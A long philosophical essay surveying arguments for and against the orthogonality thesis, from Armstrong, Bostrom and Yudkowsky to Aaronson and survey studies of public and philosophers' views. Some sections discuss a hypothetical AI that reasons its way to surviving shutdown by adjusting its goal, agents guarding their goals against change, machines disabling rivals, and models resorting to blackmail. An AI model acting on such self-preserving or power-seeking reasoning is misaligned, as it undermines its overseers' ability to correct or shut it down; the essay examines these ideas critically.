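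Armstrong then asks what could exist in our world. Suppose one of these impossible super-agents wanted *g* and designed a machine to achieve it here, using only the materials and computing power we have. It would presumably find an excellent design, and the machine could be possible even though its designer is not. Similarly, if an all-knowing engineer could draw up plans for a bridge across a certain strait, then that bridge is possible, even though there are no all-knowing engineers.

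Someone who thinks that no efficient real-world agent could have *g* must also believe that a determined human society would fail to build one, that any alien society would fail too, and that neither training by reward nor evolutionary pressure could produce one. They must even believe that a rich and highly motivated society could not pursue *g* itself. Armstrong says this last claim seems to conflict with everything we know about human nature. The society could be motivated without liking *g*. For example, a powerful and truthful being might promise it great benefits if it designed the agent and destruction if it failed, and add that nobody would ever switch the agent on.

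But a society that pursues *g* under threat wants to survive, and *g* is only a means to that. Armstrong can ignore this because he counts an agent as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. By this loose test, a dairy company that makes ice cream purely for money might have ice cream as a goal. Someone who thinks no superintelligence could want paperclips for their own sake can agree that one might make them for money. The super-agent's design raises the same doubt, since the best way to achieve *g* may be to build something with a different goal.

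These arguments make it very plausible that a highly intelligent system could *behave* as if it cared about almost anything. The worry that such a system might turn people into paperclips depends only on how it would behave, but the arguments don't quite show that it could have almost any final goal.

Armstrong has simpler evidence for agents about as intelligent as people. Humans have included saints, serial killers, conceptual artists, people who ate parts of themselves, and crowds who enjoyed watching torture. If we could copy a human brain in a computer, we could make a machine with any goal a human has ever had. These goals vary widely, though presumably nobody has ever cared only about paperclips.

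Arbital adds an argument from the number of possible minds. If it takes a million bits to specify a mind, there are 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible minds, and the claim that *some* mind has a given property has that many chances to be true. Arbital acknowledges that this argument would work equally well for any property. That is a reason for caution, because the number of possible minds only helps if a mind can have the property at all. No mind could find the largest prime number, for example, because there isn't one.

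The possibility version has exceptions, and Armstrong acknowledges them. They include agents that want to be stupid, goals too long to write down, and an agent that wants to impress people who want it to be less efficient. Another is an agent that wants to prove a mathematical statement which means, roughly, "the cleverer being this agent might become can never prove this statement." A consistent reasoner can't prove such a statement about itself, so the agent would lose its chance by becoming cleverer. But an agent can have a goal it can't achieve. Armstrong thinks an intelligent agent could try to disprove one of the basic rules of logic, and mathematicians have occasionally attempted something like it.

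There are also exceptions at the low end of intelligence. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *beliefs are chosen to serve goals* says that some goals don't fit into too simple a picture of the world, and that this kills the thesis "stone-dead". A dog, for example, can't want to reform the pension system because it has no idea what a pension is. This refutes the claim that *every* level of intelligence can be combined with every goal, but not Armstrong's narrower claim about highly intelligent agents, which would understand pensions.

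### When other agents are watching

Miller and colleagues, including Häggström, describe a larger class of exceptions. These exceptions count only against the claim that almost every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in *every* environment.

Their paper opens with a story about a paperclip machine that reaches human intelligence and realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once they could no longer stop it, and they would know this. So it rewrites its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' wishes. Later it realises that everyone else still has reason to fear it, so it gives a third of the weight to humanity.

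An example with numbers shows why this makes sense by the machine's original standard. Suppose the programmers can read its goal, and there is only a 10 per cent chance that they will leave it running if it cares only about paperclips. If it would then make a million paperclips, it can expect 100,000 on average. Suppose that with the mixed goal it would make half a million, but the chance of being left running would be 95 per cent. It can then expect 475,000, so an agent that wants only paperclips should adopt the mixed goal. A less intelligent machine might not work this out, which is why the authors think that a machine's goal depends on its intelligence.

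The argument needs other agents who can at least partly see the machine's goal, and whose treatment of the machine matters to it. If the machine is by far the most powerful agent, Miller and colleagues accept the thesis in full. If it has thousands of equally powerful rivals, they expect it to give up one bit of its goal after another to gain a small advantage. The survivors would all end up with nearly the same goal, one well suited to influencing the others.

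These are good counterexamples to the claim about every environment, but they mostly concern how long a combination of intelligence and goal can last. In the story, a machine with human intelligence that cared only about paperclips did exist, though only until the danger was noticed. Even that brief existence is enough to satisfy Bostrom's wording, "could in principle be combined".

### Is a strange goal any harder?

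Under the difficulty version of the thesis, making paperclips would be no harder for a machine that wants them than for a society that makes them because somebody threatens it. Arbital's entry, whose editors include Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, calls this the strong form.

In Yudkowsky's example, an alien pays us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them. We would predict how many paperclips each plan would produce, look for better plans, and keep growing food in the meantime. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake has to answer the same questions. So, according to the strong form of the thesis, it needn't be twisted, complicated or inefficient, and it can do at least as well as we would for the money.

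Some goals are hard to achieve whatever the reason for pursuing them. For example, we couldn't make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, even if someone paid us to. The strong form of the thesis allows for this, because it is only the claim that an agent is as tractable as its goal.

The strong form of the thesis could still be false. Suppose an agent could go on wanting paperclips for their own sake only if a blind spot stopped it from noticing how pointless they were. A mind that made paperclips for pay wouldn't need the blind spot, so it could be more intelligent. The strong form would then be false, although the possibility version might still be true. Müller and Cannon's worry about agents that reflect on their goals applies more to the strong form than to the possibility version.

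Arbital's main answer to such worries is a story about Gandhi. If somebody offered him a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he would foresee the murders and doesn't want anyone murdered. Similarly, a paperclip machine would refuse to become kind, because it would foresee fewer paperclips. It wouldn't need an extra mechanism to protect its goal, since the goal already gives it a reason to do so.

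That seems right about changes an agent can foresee and refuse, but people's aims usually change gradually, without any such choice. A woman might take a job for the salary, come to respect her colleagues, and find ten years later that she cares about the work, without ever having considered whether to become a different person. It is an open question whether an intelligent machine would have to guard against such gradual changes, and how hard that would be.

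Somebody might also object that an agent with no curiosity would be bad at science. The entry replies that anyone who says this is claiming to know a better way to make paperclips than the machine does, and that a good enough planner would study electromagnetism because it would be useful later. But knowing that a motive would be useful doesn't always produce it. For example, an insomniac may know that it would help to stop thinking about sleep, and still be unable to stop. The strong form of the thesis requires some possible design for which knowing is enough. Such a design may well exist, but nobody has shown that it does for an agent with anything like human abilities.

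### Objections from how people build AI

Nora Belrose thinks the strong form is plainly false. Developers train AI systems on large amounts of data, and she points out that the right data are much harder to find for some goals than for others. Millions of documents show people explaining things, comforting each other or mending engines, but very few show a brilliant person working to cover the planet in paperclips. Following the economist Robin Hanson, she adds that intelligence is mostly "content", meaning accumulated knowledge and skill, and that this content is not neutral between goals.

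One reply is that scarce data might make a system bad at pursuing a goal without stopping it from pursuing that goal. Another reply mentions AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess, shogi and Go extremely well without studying any human games. It played against itself, and the rules determined who had won. AlphaZero shows that a system can sometimes do without human data, but it had a perfect simulation of the games it played, and nobody has a perfect simulation of the real world.

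Belrose has a good objection to using the strong form to predict what companies will build. But Yudkowsky means the strong form as a claim about which designs are possible for someone who understands minds thoroughly, so a simple design could exist even if no company has what it needs to build it. Arbital also explicitly excludes from the thesis the idea that every way of building agents suits every goal equally well.

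Beren Millidge (2023), in *Orthogonality is expensive*, raises a different problem, which is how easily an agent's goal can be changed. He begins with an agent made of three parts, one that predicts what will happen, one that scores the results and one that searches for the plan with the best score. We could change this agent's goal by replacing the scoring part. Many real systems instead learn directly which actions score well under one scoring rule, and if we change the rule, what they have learned may be useless.

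The difference is like that between a driver with a map and a commuter who knows only one route. The driver can go anywhere but has to stop and plan. The commuter gets to the office without thinking but is lost if the office moves. Developers often prefer systems like the commuter because planning every step takes an enormous amount of computation. Some systems go further and learn only what helps with their own task. Millidge concludes that completely separating goals from the rest of the mind is one end of a trade-off, and that we shouldn't expect it by default.

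This doesn't refute the difficulty version, and Millidge doesn't claim it does. On LessWrong, where his post also appeared, he distinguishes building an agent for any goal we like from building one agent that can switch between goals while running, and says he means only the second. Suppose it costs £1 million to train a specialised system for any one of ten goals, and £8 million to train a single system that can pursue whichever of the ten we choose. The flexible system costs more, but none of the ten goals is harder to instil than the others. After readers pointed out that the thesis is about building an agent for any goal, Millidge agreed that he needed a better word than "orthogonality" and suggested "well factoredness".

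His argument does undermine one easy reason for believing the thesis, since we can't assume that an intelligent system has a separate part that holds its goal. That assumption may be closer to the truth for very capable systems, though. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to handle a wide enough range of multi-step tasks must have learned a model that predicts its surroundings, and that we can extract this model from its behavior. Similarly, a commuter who could reach every address in the city must have something like a map in his head. The proof doesn't show that an agent's knowledge is stored separately from its goals, but somebody else could use the extracted model to pursue a different goal, just as they could copy the commuter's map and go somewhere he would never want to go.

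### From possible to probable

Belrose argues that the orthogonality thesis is trivial, false or unintelligible, depending on what it means, a charge she discussed at length with the philosopher and psychologist Lance Bush. The possibility version is close to trivial, in the sense that hardly anyone in the recent debate denies it, though it still needs an argument and some exceptions. She thinks the difficulty version is false, and it is at least a substantial claim that could be false. The likelihood version is unintelligible unless someone says which agents it is about.

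She also thinks that people mistakenly infer an alarming conclusion from the harmless version. She takes the straightforward reading of *Superintelligence* to be that Bostrom shows bad goals are possible and then treats them as probable. The Effective Altruism Forum post that counted two and a half orthogonality theses makes the same complaint in more detail. It separates the claim that bad goals are possible from two bolder ones. The first is that there is a substantial chance that AI will be unfriendly. The second is that intelligence and goals are almost unconnected, so a superintelligence would almost certainly have goals incompatible with human life.

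The post's author thinks the name causes part of the confusion, because many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". In a small poll, 14 of 16 people took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. They may have meant only that neither logically implies the other. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose an answer about what is possible. A clearer example of this confusion is a paper on emergency food supplies that cites Bostrom for the claim that an advanced AI's goals would be "essentially arbitrary".

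The author also objects to Armstrong's sentence that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on the final goals an agent *could* have. The word "could" shows that Armstrong was making a weaker claim than that all goals are about equally likely, but the sentence is easy to misread that way, and he might have made his meaning plainer.

The passage in *Superintelligence* that seems most open to the charge of triviality is about the number pi. Bostrom warns that we can't "blithely assume" that a superintelligence will have the values we associate with wise people, such as benevolence and humility. He says it may be possible to build one that values human welfare, but it is just as possible, and "technically a lot easier", to build one that values only calculating the digits of pi. He concludes that, unless people make a special effort, the first superintelligence may have some random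 or very simple goal of this kind.

Bostrom supports his conclusion with a separate premise, that simple goals are easier to build, which gives a reason to expect such a machine. Inferring the conclusion from the mere possibility of such a machine would have been a bad mistake, because many possible things are unlikely. He uses the thesis itself only to stop people from assuming that intelligence will make the machine wise.

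Belrose answers that if he were not making the mistake, he would hardly have needed to mention such a weak claim. This seems unfair, because people do make the assumption he was warning against. But the passage would be clearer if he had said outright that possibility proves nothing about probability.

The premise that simple goals are easier to build deserves more criticism than it has had, because a goal that is easy to write down may not be easy to train. It may have looked reasonable in 2014, when it was natural to imagine programmers writing a goal into a machine, since a rule for calculating pi is short and nobody can write down a rule for human welfare. But developers of language models begin with a vast quantity of human writing, and it is not obvious how a system that learned from all of it would come to care only about pi. The premise is also hard to reconcile with the view that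 a superintelligence's goals would be arbitrary, because it implies that some goals are more likely than others.

### What would intelligence tell us?

Taken strictly, the likelihood version is almost certainly false, because a single goal that correlates with intelligence is enough to refute it. Wanting to be stupid is one such goal, since a highly intelligent agent is less likely to have it. The interesting question is whether we can infer anything about the goals we care about from an agent's intelligence.

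It could do so without making anyone good. Large airliners crash far less often than home-made gliders, and this is not because size makes an aircraft safe. Airlines and governments insist on safety when hundreds of lives are at stake. In the same way, if the people who build the most intelligent machines take the most trouble over their goals, intelligence and good goals will go together, at least as long as the builders succeed. The Effective Altruism Forum post includes this among several reasons to think a connection is possible. (Railton's suggestion that ethical and other learning share a root would be another.)

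Armstrong begins his paper with human examples that seem to count against a connection between intelligence and goodness. Darwin was humanitarian, Newton was vindictive, Edison was ruthless in business, and the scientist Shirō Ishii ran Japan's biological warfare programme. These examples show that brilliant people can have very different characters. But we could make a list like this even if 99 brilliant people in 100 were kind. To find out whether intelligence predicts goodness, we would have to compare the proportion of good people at different levels of intelligence, and the result would apply only to human beings.

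### Selection for intelligence

A LessWrong post from April 2026, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, accepts that a brilliant paperclip machine could exist and that intelligence doesn't lead to human morality. But its author denies that an agent that kept improving itself would be likely to go on caring about something as trivial as paperclips. When agents compete, he expects those that want to become more intelligent to win. He takes the idea from the philosopher Nick Land, who thinks that means such as surviving and gathering resources become ends in themselves.

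The argument begins with the difficulty of keeping a simple goal. As a machine whose goal is to make paperclips improves its physics, it may come to describe the world in terms that don't include paperclips. It then has to decide which arrangements of matter still count, such as a wire with one bend too few. It also has to reject changes to itself that would make it more adaptable but less devoted to paperclips. Rivals that care directly about becoming more capable can avoid these problems. As evidence that goals grow along with intelligence, the author cites humans, whose urge to explore the next valley has led to maps of radiation from the early universe.

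Small disadvantages can matter a lot if the competition is long. Suppose the paperclip machine's rival increases its resources by an extra 1 per cent each round. After ten rounds, the rival has only about 10 per cent more than it would otherwise have had. After a thousand rounds, it has about 21,000 times as much. The disadvantage therefore matters much less if someone stops the competition early.

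The author admits that the strongest objection is that a machine with a silly goal, such as making paperclips, might win quickly, disable all its rivals and never have to compete again. He replies that it would still have to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for dangers it couldn't foresee, all of which reward more intelligence. That is true, but it doesn't follow that the machine would have to want intelligence for its own sake, since it could become as intelligent as it needed to be to protect its paperclips.

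His account of the difficulties is also one-sided. "More intelligence" is not obviously easier to define in the language of physics than "more paperclips". There are many ways to be more intelligent, and a machine that cared about intelligence would have to decide which of them counted. This might well take longer than it would take a paperclip machine to decide which pieces of bent wire counted as paperclips.

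The author finds it odd that a machine could be intelligent enough to conquer its rivals yet never notice that its goal was an accident of training. Critics on the forum answered that the machine would notice but not care. Similarly, most people who know that their love for their children comes from natural selection still love their children.

In the post's discussion, another reader doubted that the most intelligent agents always win. He gave the example of ants, which are very successful because they fit their surroundings well. If small, simple agents could copy themselves with few resources and adopt one another's methods, they might beat a few highly intelligent ones. The author could reply that ants are not competing with us to run the planet, though they have thrived without doing so.

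The author says he would reconsider if increasingly capable systems kept exactly the goals they were trained for while their understanding of the world changed, or if agents that sought intelligence kept losing to agents with narrow aims. These are real tests, whereas we can't test claims about the set of all possible minds. But even if he is right, we would be little safer, because a machine that wanted only to become more intelligent could also use us for raw material. His argument would refute the likelihood version of the thesis without making good goals any more probable.

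### Can an intelligent agent have only one goal?

Francis Heylighen is more optimistic in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026), which tries to explain why what an animal learns depends on what it needs. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before it can be poisoned, so the taste is both a warning about the future and a reason to act. Evolution has given each species many such signals, which guide what it notices and avoids.

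Heylighen thinks any intelligent agent needs something similar because there are too many possibilities to consider one by one. A chess game has about 30 possible moves at each turn and lasts about 60 turns, so it can go in 30<sup>60</sup>, or roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, ways. No computer could examine them all, and the real world is much more complicated. This is his version of what AI researchers call the *frame problem*, which is how to work out what is relevant without first checking everything. He argues that values solve it by directing an agent's attention. A machine that cared only about paperclips would lack this guidance and get lost among the endless possible obstacles to making them, from earthquakes to burrowing rodents.

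If this is right, a single simple goal would make an agent less intelligent, which would cast doubt on the possibility and difficulty versions of the thesis as well as the likelihood version.

An agent does need to know what is relevant, but the chess example suggests that relevance to a single aim can be enough. The best chess programs aim only to win, and they play far better than any human without examining every possible game. AlphaZero learned from experience which positions were promising and used this to decide which moves to consider. Similarly, a paperclip machine might ignore nearly everything about a rodent except whether it was likely to chew through a cable. Heylighen could reply that chess is a closed world and that these methods don't carry over to an open one. That may be so, but then the difficulty comes from the open world, and an agent with many values would face it too.

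Heylighen's argument about language models is more persuasive. These models learn by predicting how human texts continue, and most of the people who wrote those texts disapproved of murder. So a model will almost always complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" with "wrong" or something similar. Heylighen says that a model asked to design a better paperclip factory will never suggest using human flesh, because nothing in its training texts would make that a plausible next step. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis "does not apply" to language models, because they learn knowledge and values from the same sentences.

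This argument has some merit, because it gives a specific reason why one group of intelligent systems should be more likely to have some values than others. But people have also written war memoirs, crime novels and extortion letters, and a model that has learned from these can continue them too. Heylighen himself says that developers must train models to refuse dangerous requests, that users sometimes get round this training, and that a model might resort to blackmail while trying to help somebody keep his job. If knowledge always brought good values, developers would not need to train models to refuse.

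Heylighen also cites studies in which models that reason better give better answers to moral dilemmas. But Dung's imaginary author of ethics papers shows that someone can know the right answer without caring about it. And if developers then train a model by rewarding it for results, they may change what it does without removing anything it knows. The connection Heylighen describes depends on what people wrote and how developers use it, so we can't assume it will hold for intelligent systems trained in other ways.

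## If the thesis is obvious, who has denied it?

Hardly anyone in the recent debate denies that a brilliant agent with terrible goals could exist, but the claim may be new to people who haven't spent years arguing about it. The blogger who put the thesis's probability near 50 per cent complains in *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* that effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, treat it as virtually certain. Armstrong wrote for people who assumed that a clever enough machine would find the right morality, and said his paper would succeed if it forced them to argue for that assumption.

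### Yudkowsky's early view

Yudkowsky, who now warns that superintelligent machines could destroy us, used to assume that they would be good. As a young man he wanted to build them as soon as possible. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, Yudkowsky (1999) said that humanity's role was "to become or create our successors". In an email that December, he said the goal was something substantially smarter than a human being in every field, from science to philosophy, that would end human history before it got ugly. He admitted that we don't really know what would come next, because we would have to be as smart as such machines to know what they would do.

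His document takes "What is the meaning of life?" to mean something like "What is the intelligent choice to make?" *Real meaning of life has been found*, a LessWrong post by an admirer of the document, quotes him asking whether an AI that began with no goals could reason its way to some, and answering "Yes". The argument for building such an AI goes roughly like this.

1. Either something is really worth doing or nothing is.
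2. If nothing is, no choice is better than any other, so we lose nothing by building a superintelligence.
3. If something is, we may not know what it is, but a superintelligence could find out and would then do it.
4. Whatever it turns out to be, whether joy, truth or freedom, a superintelligence could do it better than we can.
5. So the intelligent choice is to build one.

This argument is ingenious because we can use it to decide what to do without knowing what is good. But the third step assumes that a machine that found out what was worth doing would do it, and according to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence doesn't guarantee this. The second step is also doubtful, because someone who thinks that nothing is objectively worth doing may still very much want her children to live.

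A reader who replied to the admirer's post raised another difficulty. It is hard to see why the machine would work out which goals it should have if it starts with none, or why discovering a better goal would make it switch if it already has one, such as finishing the calculation. Similarly, a man who takes a careers test out of boredom may learn that he would make an excellent dentist and still not want to be one.

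Yudkowsky gave up the argument slowly. *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) describes how, in 2001, he kept finding new justifications for the same plan. He admitted that other outcomes were becoming more probable but never said that he had been wrong. According to the summary in a later "rerun" of the essay, he saw his mistakes when he imagined an *optimisation process*, meaning anything that steers the world towards some outcomes rather than others, as natural selection does. If a superintelligence is a very powerful optimisation process, we have no particular reason to expect it to look for the meaning of life. And if somebody could build one that steered towards the right outcomes, somebody could presumably build another that differed only in where it steered.

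The LessWrong reply to Belrose uses this history against her charge that the thesis is trivial, false or unintelligible. It tells the story as if Yudkowsky were two people. "E. Yudkowsky" ran an organisation for creating advanced AI and wanted to rush ahead so that the AI could work out the meaning of life. "Eliezer Y." then used the orthogonality thesis and related ideas to talk him out of it. The reply concludes that a claim that can change someone's mind in this way is useful and not trivial.

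It took a clever man years to see the thesis, which is a good answer to anyone who says it is too obvious to be worth stating. The thesis could still be true by definition, because people can also take years to see what follows from a definition.

A commenter pointed out that the old argument doesn't rule out paperclips as the meaning of life. The reply's author agreed, and said the argument would therefore equally support building a machine to turn the world into paperclips. But he thought nobody would take this possibility seriously without first accepting the thesis.

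A commenter objected that Yudkowsky could have rejected his old argument without accepting the thesis. Someone might accept the thesis and still want to build a superintelligence, because if it can have any goal, we only need to give it a good one. They might also reject the thesis and still think building one is a terrible idea.

The commenter seems to be right. A person who had never considered the thesis could still notice that the second step is doubtful, or that an agent with no goals would probably do nothing. But the thesis can be useful even if it isn't the only way to refute a bad argument.

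Not everyone has followed Yudkowsky in abandoning his early view. The admirer thinks Yudkowsky did so because of "irrational beliefs" and is looking for other people who still hold the view. *What does Eliezer Yudkowsky think of the meaning of life now?*, a question from another reader, says the old conclusion looks very logical, though its author also regards what Yudkowsky wanted as an extreme threat to humanity.

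### Aaronson on education

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, written while he was working on safety at OpenAI, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson rejects what he calls the "practically-relevant version" of the thesis, which concerns the minds that people are likely to build. He accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as there are people with IQs of 180 who have mastered philosophy and science and now care mostly about heroin. But he thinks intelligence and goals normally diverge that far only when somebody or something separates them.

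He says that at most he believes in the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". If intelligence and goodness were at right angles, an agent could travel any distance along one line without moving along the other. If the angle were 80 degrees, 100 steps towards greater intelligence would also take it about 17 steps towards goodness. (The figure of 80 degrees is only an illustration.)

Aaronson's main argument is about education. If we accept the practical version, he says, we can't expect education and knowledge to make people morally better. They would help people who share our values and make everyone else more dangerous. He rejects the practical version because he thinks education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them. In his view, it has widened their sympathies and led to the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women. He allows for exceptions, such as A. Q.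 Khan, who he thinks should never have learned how to build nuclear weapons.

I think Joshua Zelinsky, a reader of Aaronson's blog, gave the right answer: education may improve human beings because of the kind of brain they have. A girl who reads about the slave ships may come to hate slavery, but she probably already disliked the thought of people chained up in the dark. She learned from the book where it was happening. The book would not have the same effect on a reader who had never minded anyone's suffering, and a slave trader might use it to run his trade better. So education can morally improve people without improving every mind that could learn the same facts.

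In the LessWrong discussion of *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, another reader doubted the premise. He said it had never occurred to him that academics believed college made their students more ethical, and that this would be worth testing. Aaronson's own view is more qualified than his argument suggests. He told one critic that in his experience kindliness doesn't correlate with education or intelligence, but he thinks the ability to make morally justified decisions in unfamiliar situations does.

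### Scientists and the Nazis

Aaronson also calls the Second World War a huge test of the orthogonality thesis. He says the Nazis with doctorates and professorships were mostly second-rate people who resented their betters, with a few exceptions such as the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan. The Allies had Einstein's generation of refugees and many other great scientists, and he thinks they won partly because a more moral side attracts more intelligent people.

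One of Aaronson's readers, Tom Bouely, listed brilliant people who served bad causes, including Fritz Haber, who developed chemical weapons for Germany in the First World War, and engineers whose rockets were built by concentration camp prisoners. Aaronson answered that the good side had better scientists. Another reader pointed out that the Soviet army did most of the fighting against Germany, and that Stalin had purged huge numbers of intellectuals. These facts are a serious problem for the claim that the more enlightened side won.

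Another problem with the example is that many of the scientists who left Germany were Jewish or had Jewish families, and the Nazis had dismissed them from their posts. Einstein didn't need unusual moral insight to see that the Nazis were his enemies. A fairer test would compare great scientists whom the Nazis left alone with ordinary Germans in the same position. Aaronson mentions Max Planck and David Hilbert, who despised Hitler's ideas, and they are better evidence for his view than the refugees are.

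Dung takes the example more seriously and accepts that the scientists' intelligence may have helped them see what was wrong with Nazism. His answer, which resembles the story of Gandhi and the pill, is that seeing what is right doesn't give an agent a reason to change a final goal that has nothing to do with morality. This explains why a machine might keep a bad goal, but not why the scientists behaved well. They presumably cared about decency already, and their intelligence helped them see what it required.

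Yudkowsky replied to Aaronson that all the evidence came from human beings, who share many emotions and, in recent times, much of their culture. He said a paperclip machine might well reflect on itself, but an agent could settle on many different sets of goals after reflection, and where it ends up depends on where it starts. Aaronson answered that of course his evidence was about humans, since the only alternatives were proving theorems or doing experiments. He added that he had never denied that paperclip machines were possible, but he expected future machines to learn about the world and about what they ought to do together, as language models seem to.

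So they agree on the possibility version. Aaronson denies something closer to the likelihood version, applied to the systems people will probably build. He told another critic that he was far from confident even about that, and that his analogies only lowered his estimate of the chance that AI would destroy the world.

### What the British public expects

Most people have never heard of the thesis but may still hold opinions that conflict with it. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett looked for such opinions in nine studies of about 3,900 people, mostly British. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to search the data for a preferred result.

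In one study, 695 people read about either a machine called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. Some read that experts had found Tom's or OmegaAI's intelligence to be extremely high, and others read that it was very low. They then rated how moral they expected him or it to be, on a scale from 1 to 7. (Other participants read about Tom's or OmegaAI's morality and guessed at the intelligence.) The more intelligent versions got higher moral ratings. The description of intelligence accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in these ratings, once the researchers had allowed for whether people read about Tom or OmegaAI.

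In a second study, 739 people gave their ratings before and after a breakthrough. Tom took a pill that made him superhumanly intelligent, while an advance in machine learning made OmegaAI more intelligent. The increase in intelligence raised both moral ratings, but OmegaAI's rose 0.89 points more than Tom's.

These people may only have meant that a clever machine would know more about morality, which nobody needs to deny. So in three further studies Myers and Everett defined intelligence as the ability to achieve whatever goals one has, much as Bostrom does. They also asked separately about moral competence, such as whether OmegaAI would understand moral norms, and moral motivation, such as whether it would want to help others. Among 353 people, the description of intelligence accounted for about 50 per cent of the variation in ratings of competence and 16 per cent for motivation, calculated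 in the same way. So people distinguished between moral competence and moral motivation, but they expected a more intelligent machine to have more of both.

The last study asked 365 people directly how much an increase in intelligence would change each quality. The table gives the average expected change divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much the answers varied. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

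| Expected increase in | OmegaAI | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Moral motivation | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Danger | 0.46 | 0.20 |

People therefore expected a more intelligent machine to be both more trustworthy and more dangerous. These expectations are compatible, because we can trust a surgeon more than a barber and still know that she could do us more harm. But the results on danger varied between studies, and in one, people thought OmegaAI would become slightly *less* dangerous.

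I have two doubts about the results on motivation. First, in the studies that separated caring from knowing, people compared high intelligence with very low intelligence. A machine that can barely achieve anything may be too dim to have an idea of fairness, and defenders of the thesis already make exceptions for goals that a mind is too simple to hold. In two of the pilot studies, OmegaAI's counterpart started at about the level of current AI systems, and people still expected it to become more moral, but those studies didn't separate knowing from caring. Second, one of the three questions about motivation asked how "unbiased and impartial" the agent would be, and someone might expect a clever machine to make fewer biased mistakes without expecting it to care about anyone.

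Even if we set these doubts aside, the participants did not exactly deny the thesis. Someone who expects tall people to be heavier can still accept that some are thin. Myers and Everett acknowledge that their participants may not reject the thesis in the philosophers' sense. They add that the participants' expectation may be roughly correct at present, since more capable AI systems do tend to agree better with human moral intuitions. But they attribute this mainly to the effort developers put into safety training. People who attribute it to intelligence may see less need for that training.

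### Counting the philosophers

Dung cites a 2020 survey by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy. About 65 per cent of specialists favoured moral realism and about 41 per cent favoured motivational internalism. People who hold both views may seem to be opponents of the orthogonality thesis.

We can't work out from the totals alone how many people hold both views. The share could be as low as 6 per cent, since 65 and 41 add up to 106, or as high as 41 per cent, if every internalist were also a realist. Dung's estimate, below 27 per cent, depends on a guess about how the two views correlate.

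A writer on LessWrong tried to do better by looking at individual answers. He used the 2009 survey, which had 3,226 respondents, including 1,803 philosophers with doctorates or teaching posts. He downloaded the answers respondents had made public and left out anyone who had picked an "other" option on the relevant questions. He counted everyone who was not both a realist and an internalist as accepting the orthogonality thesis, and got 66 per cent.

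This number is very weak evidence that these philosophers deny the thesis. Bostrom did not name the thesis until 2012, so none of them had discussed it under that name. Many were probably thinking only of human beings when they answered. A philosopher can also hold both views and accept the thesis, since she may think that some moral truths can't be discovered through intelligence, or that a stronger desire can override the motive they produce.

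Someone can also lack one of the views and still reject the thesis. Korsgaard thinks morality comes from what is involved in valuing anything at all, not from moral facts that are there for us to discover. Someone who agreed with her might well tick "anti-realism" and still deny that a coherent agent could care only about paperclips. Nick Land rejects the thesis for reasons unrelated to morality. He thinks the pursuit of survival and resources drives out other goals.

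The writer also misdescribed what an opponent has to believe. He contrasted the thesis with the claim that all sufficiently intelligent agents would end up with the same motivations. Armstrong distinguishes a claim like this, which he calls *convergence*, from *incompleteness*, the claim that there are some goals no superintelligence we designed could have. Incompleteness is enough to contradict the thesis. A philosopher who thought superintelligent machines could want many different things, but never paperclips, would reject the thesis without believing in convergence.

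When readers raised some of these objections, they were told that the true figure might be between 50 and 80 per cent. But some errors raise the figure, others lower it, and nobody knows by how much, so even that range is a guess. It would be better to ask philosophers directly whether a machine could plan brilliantly while caring only about paperclips, and whether they would expect us to build one.
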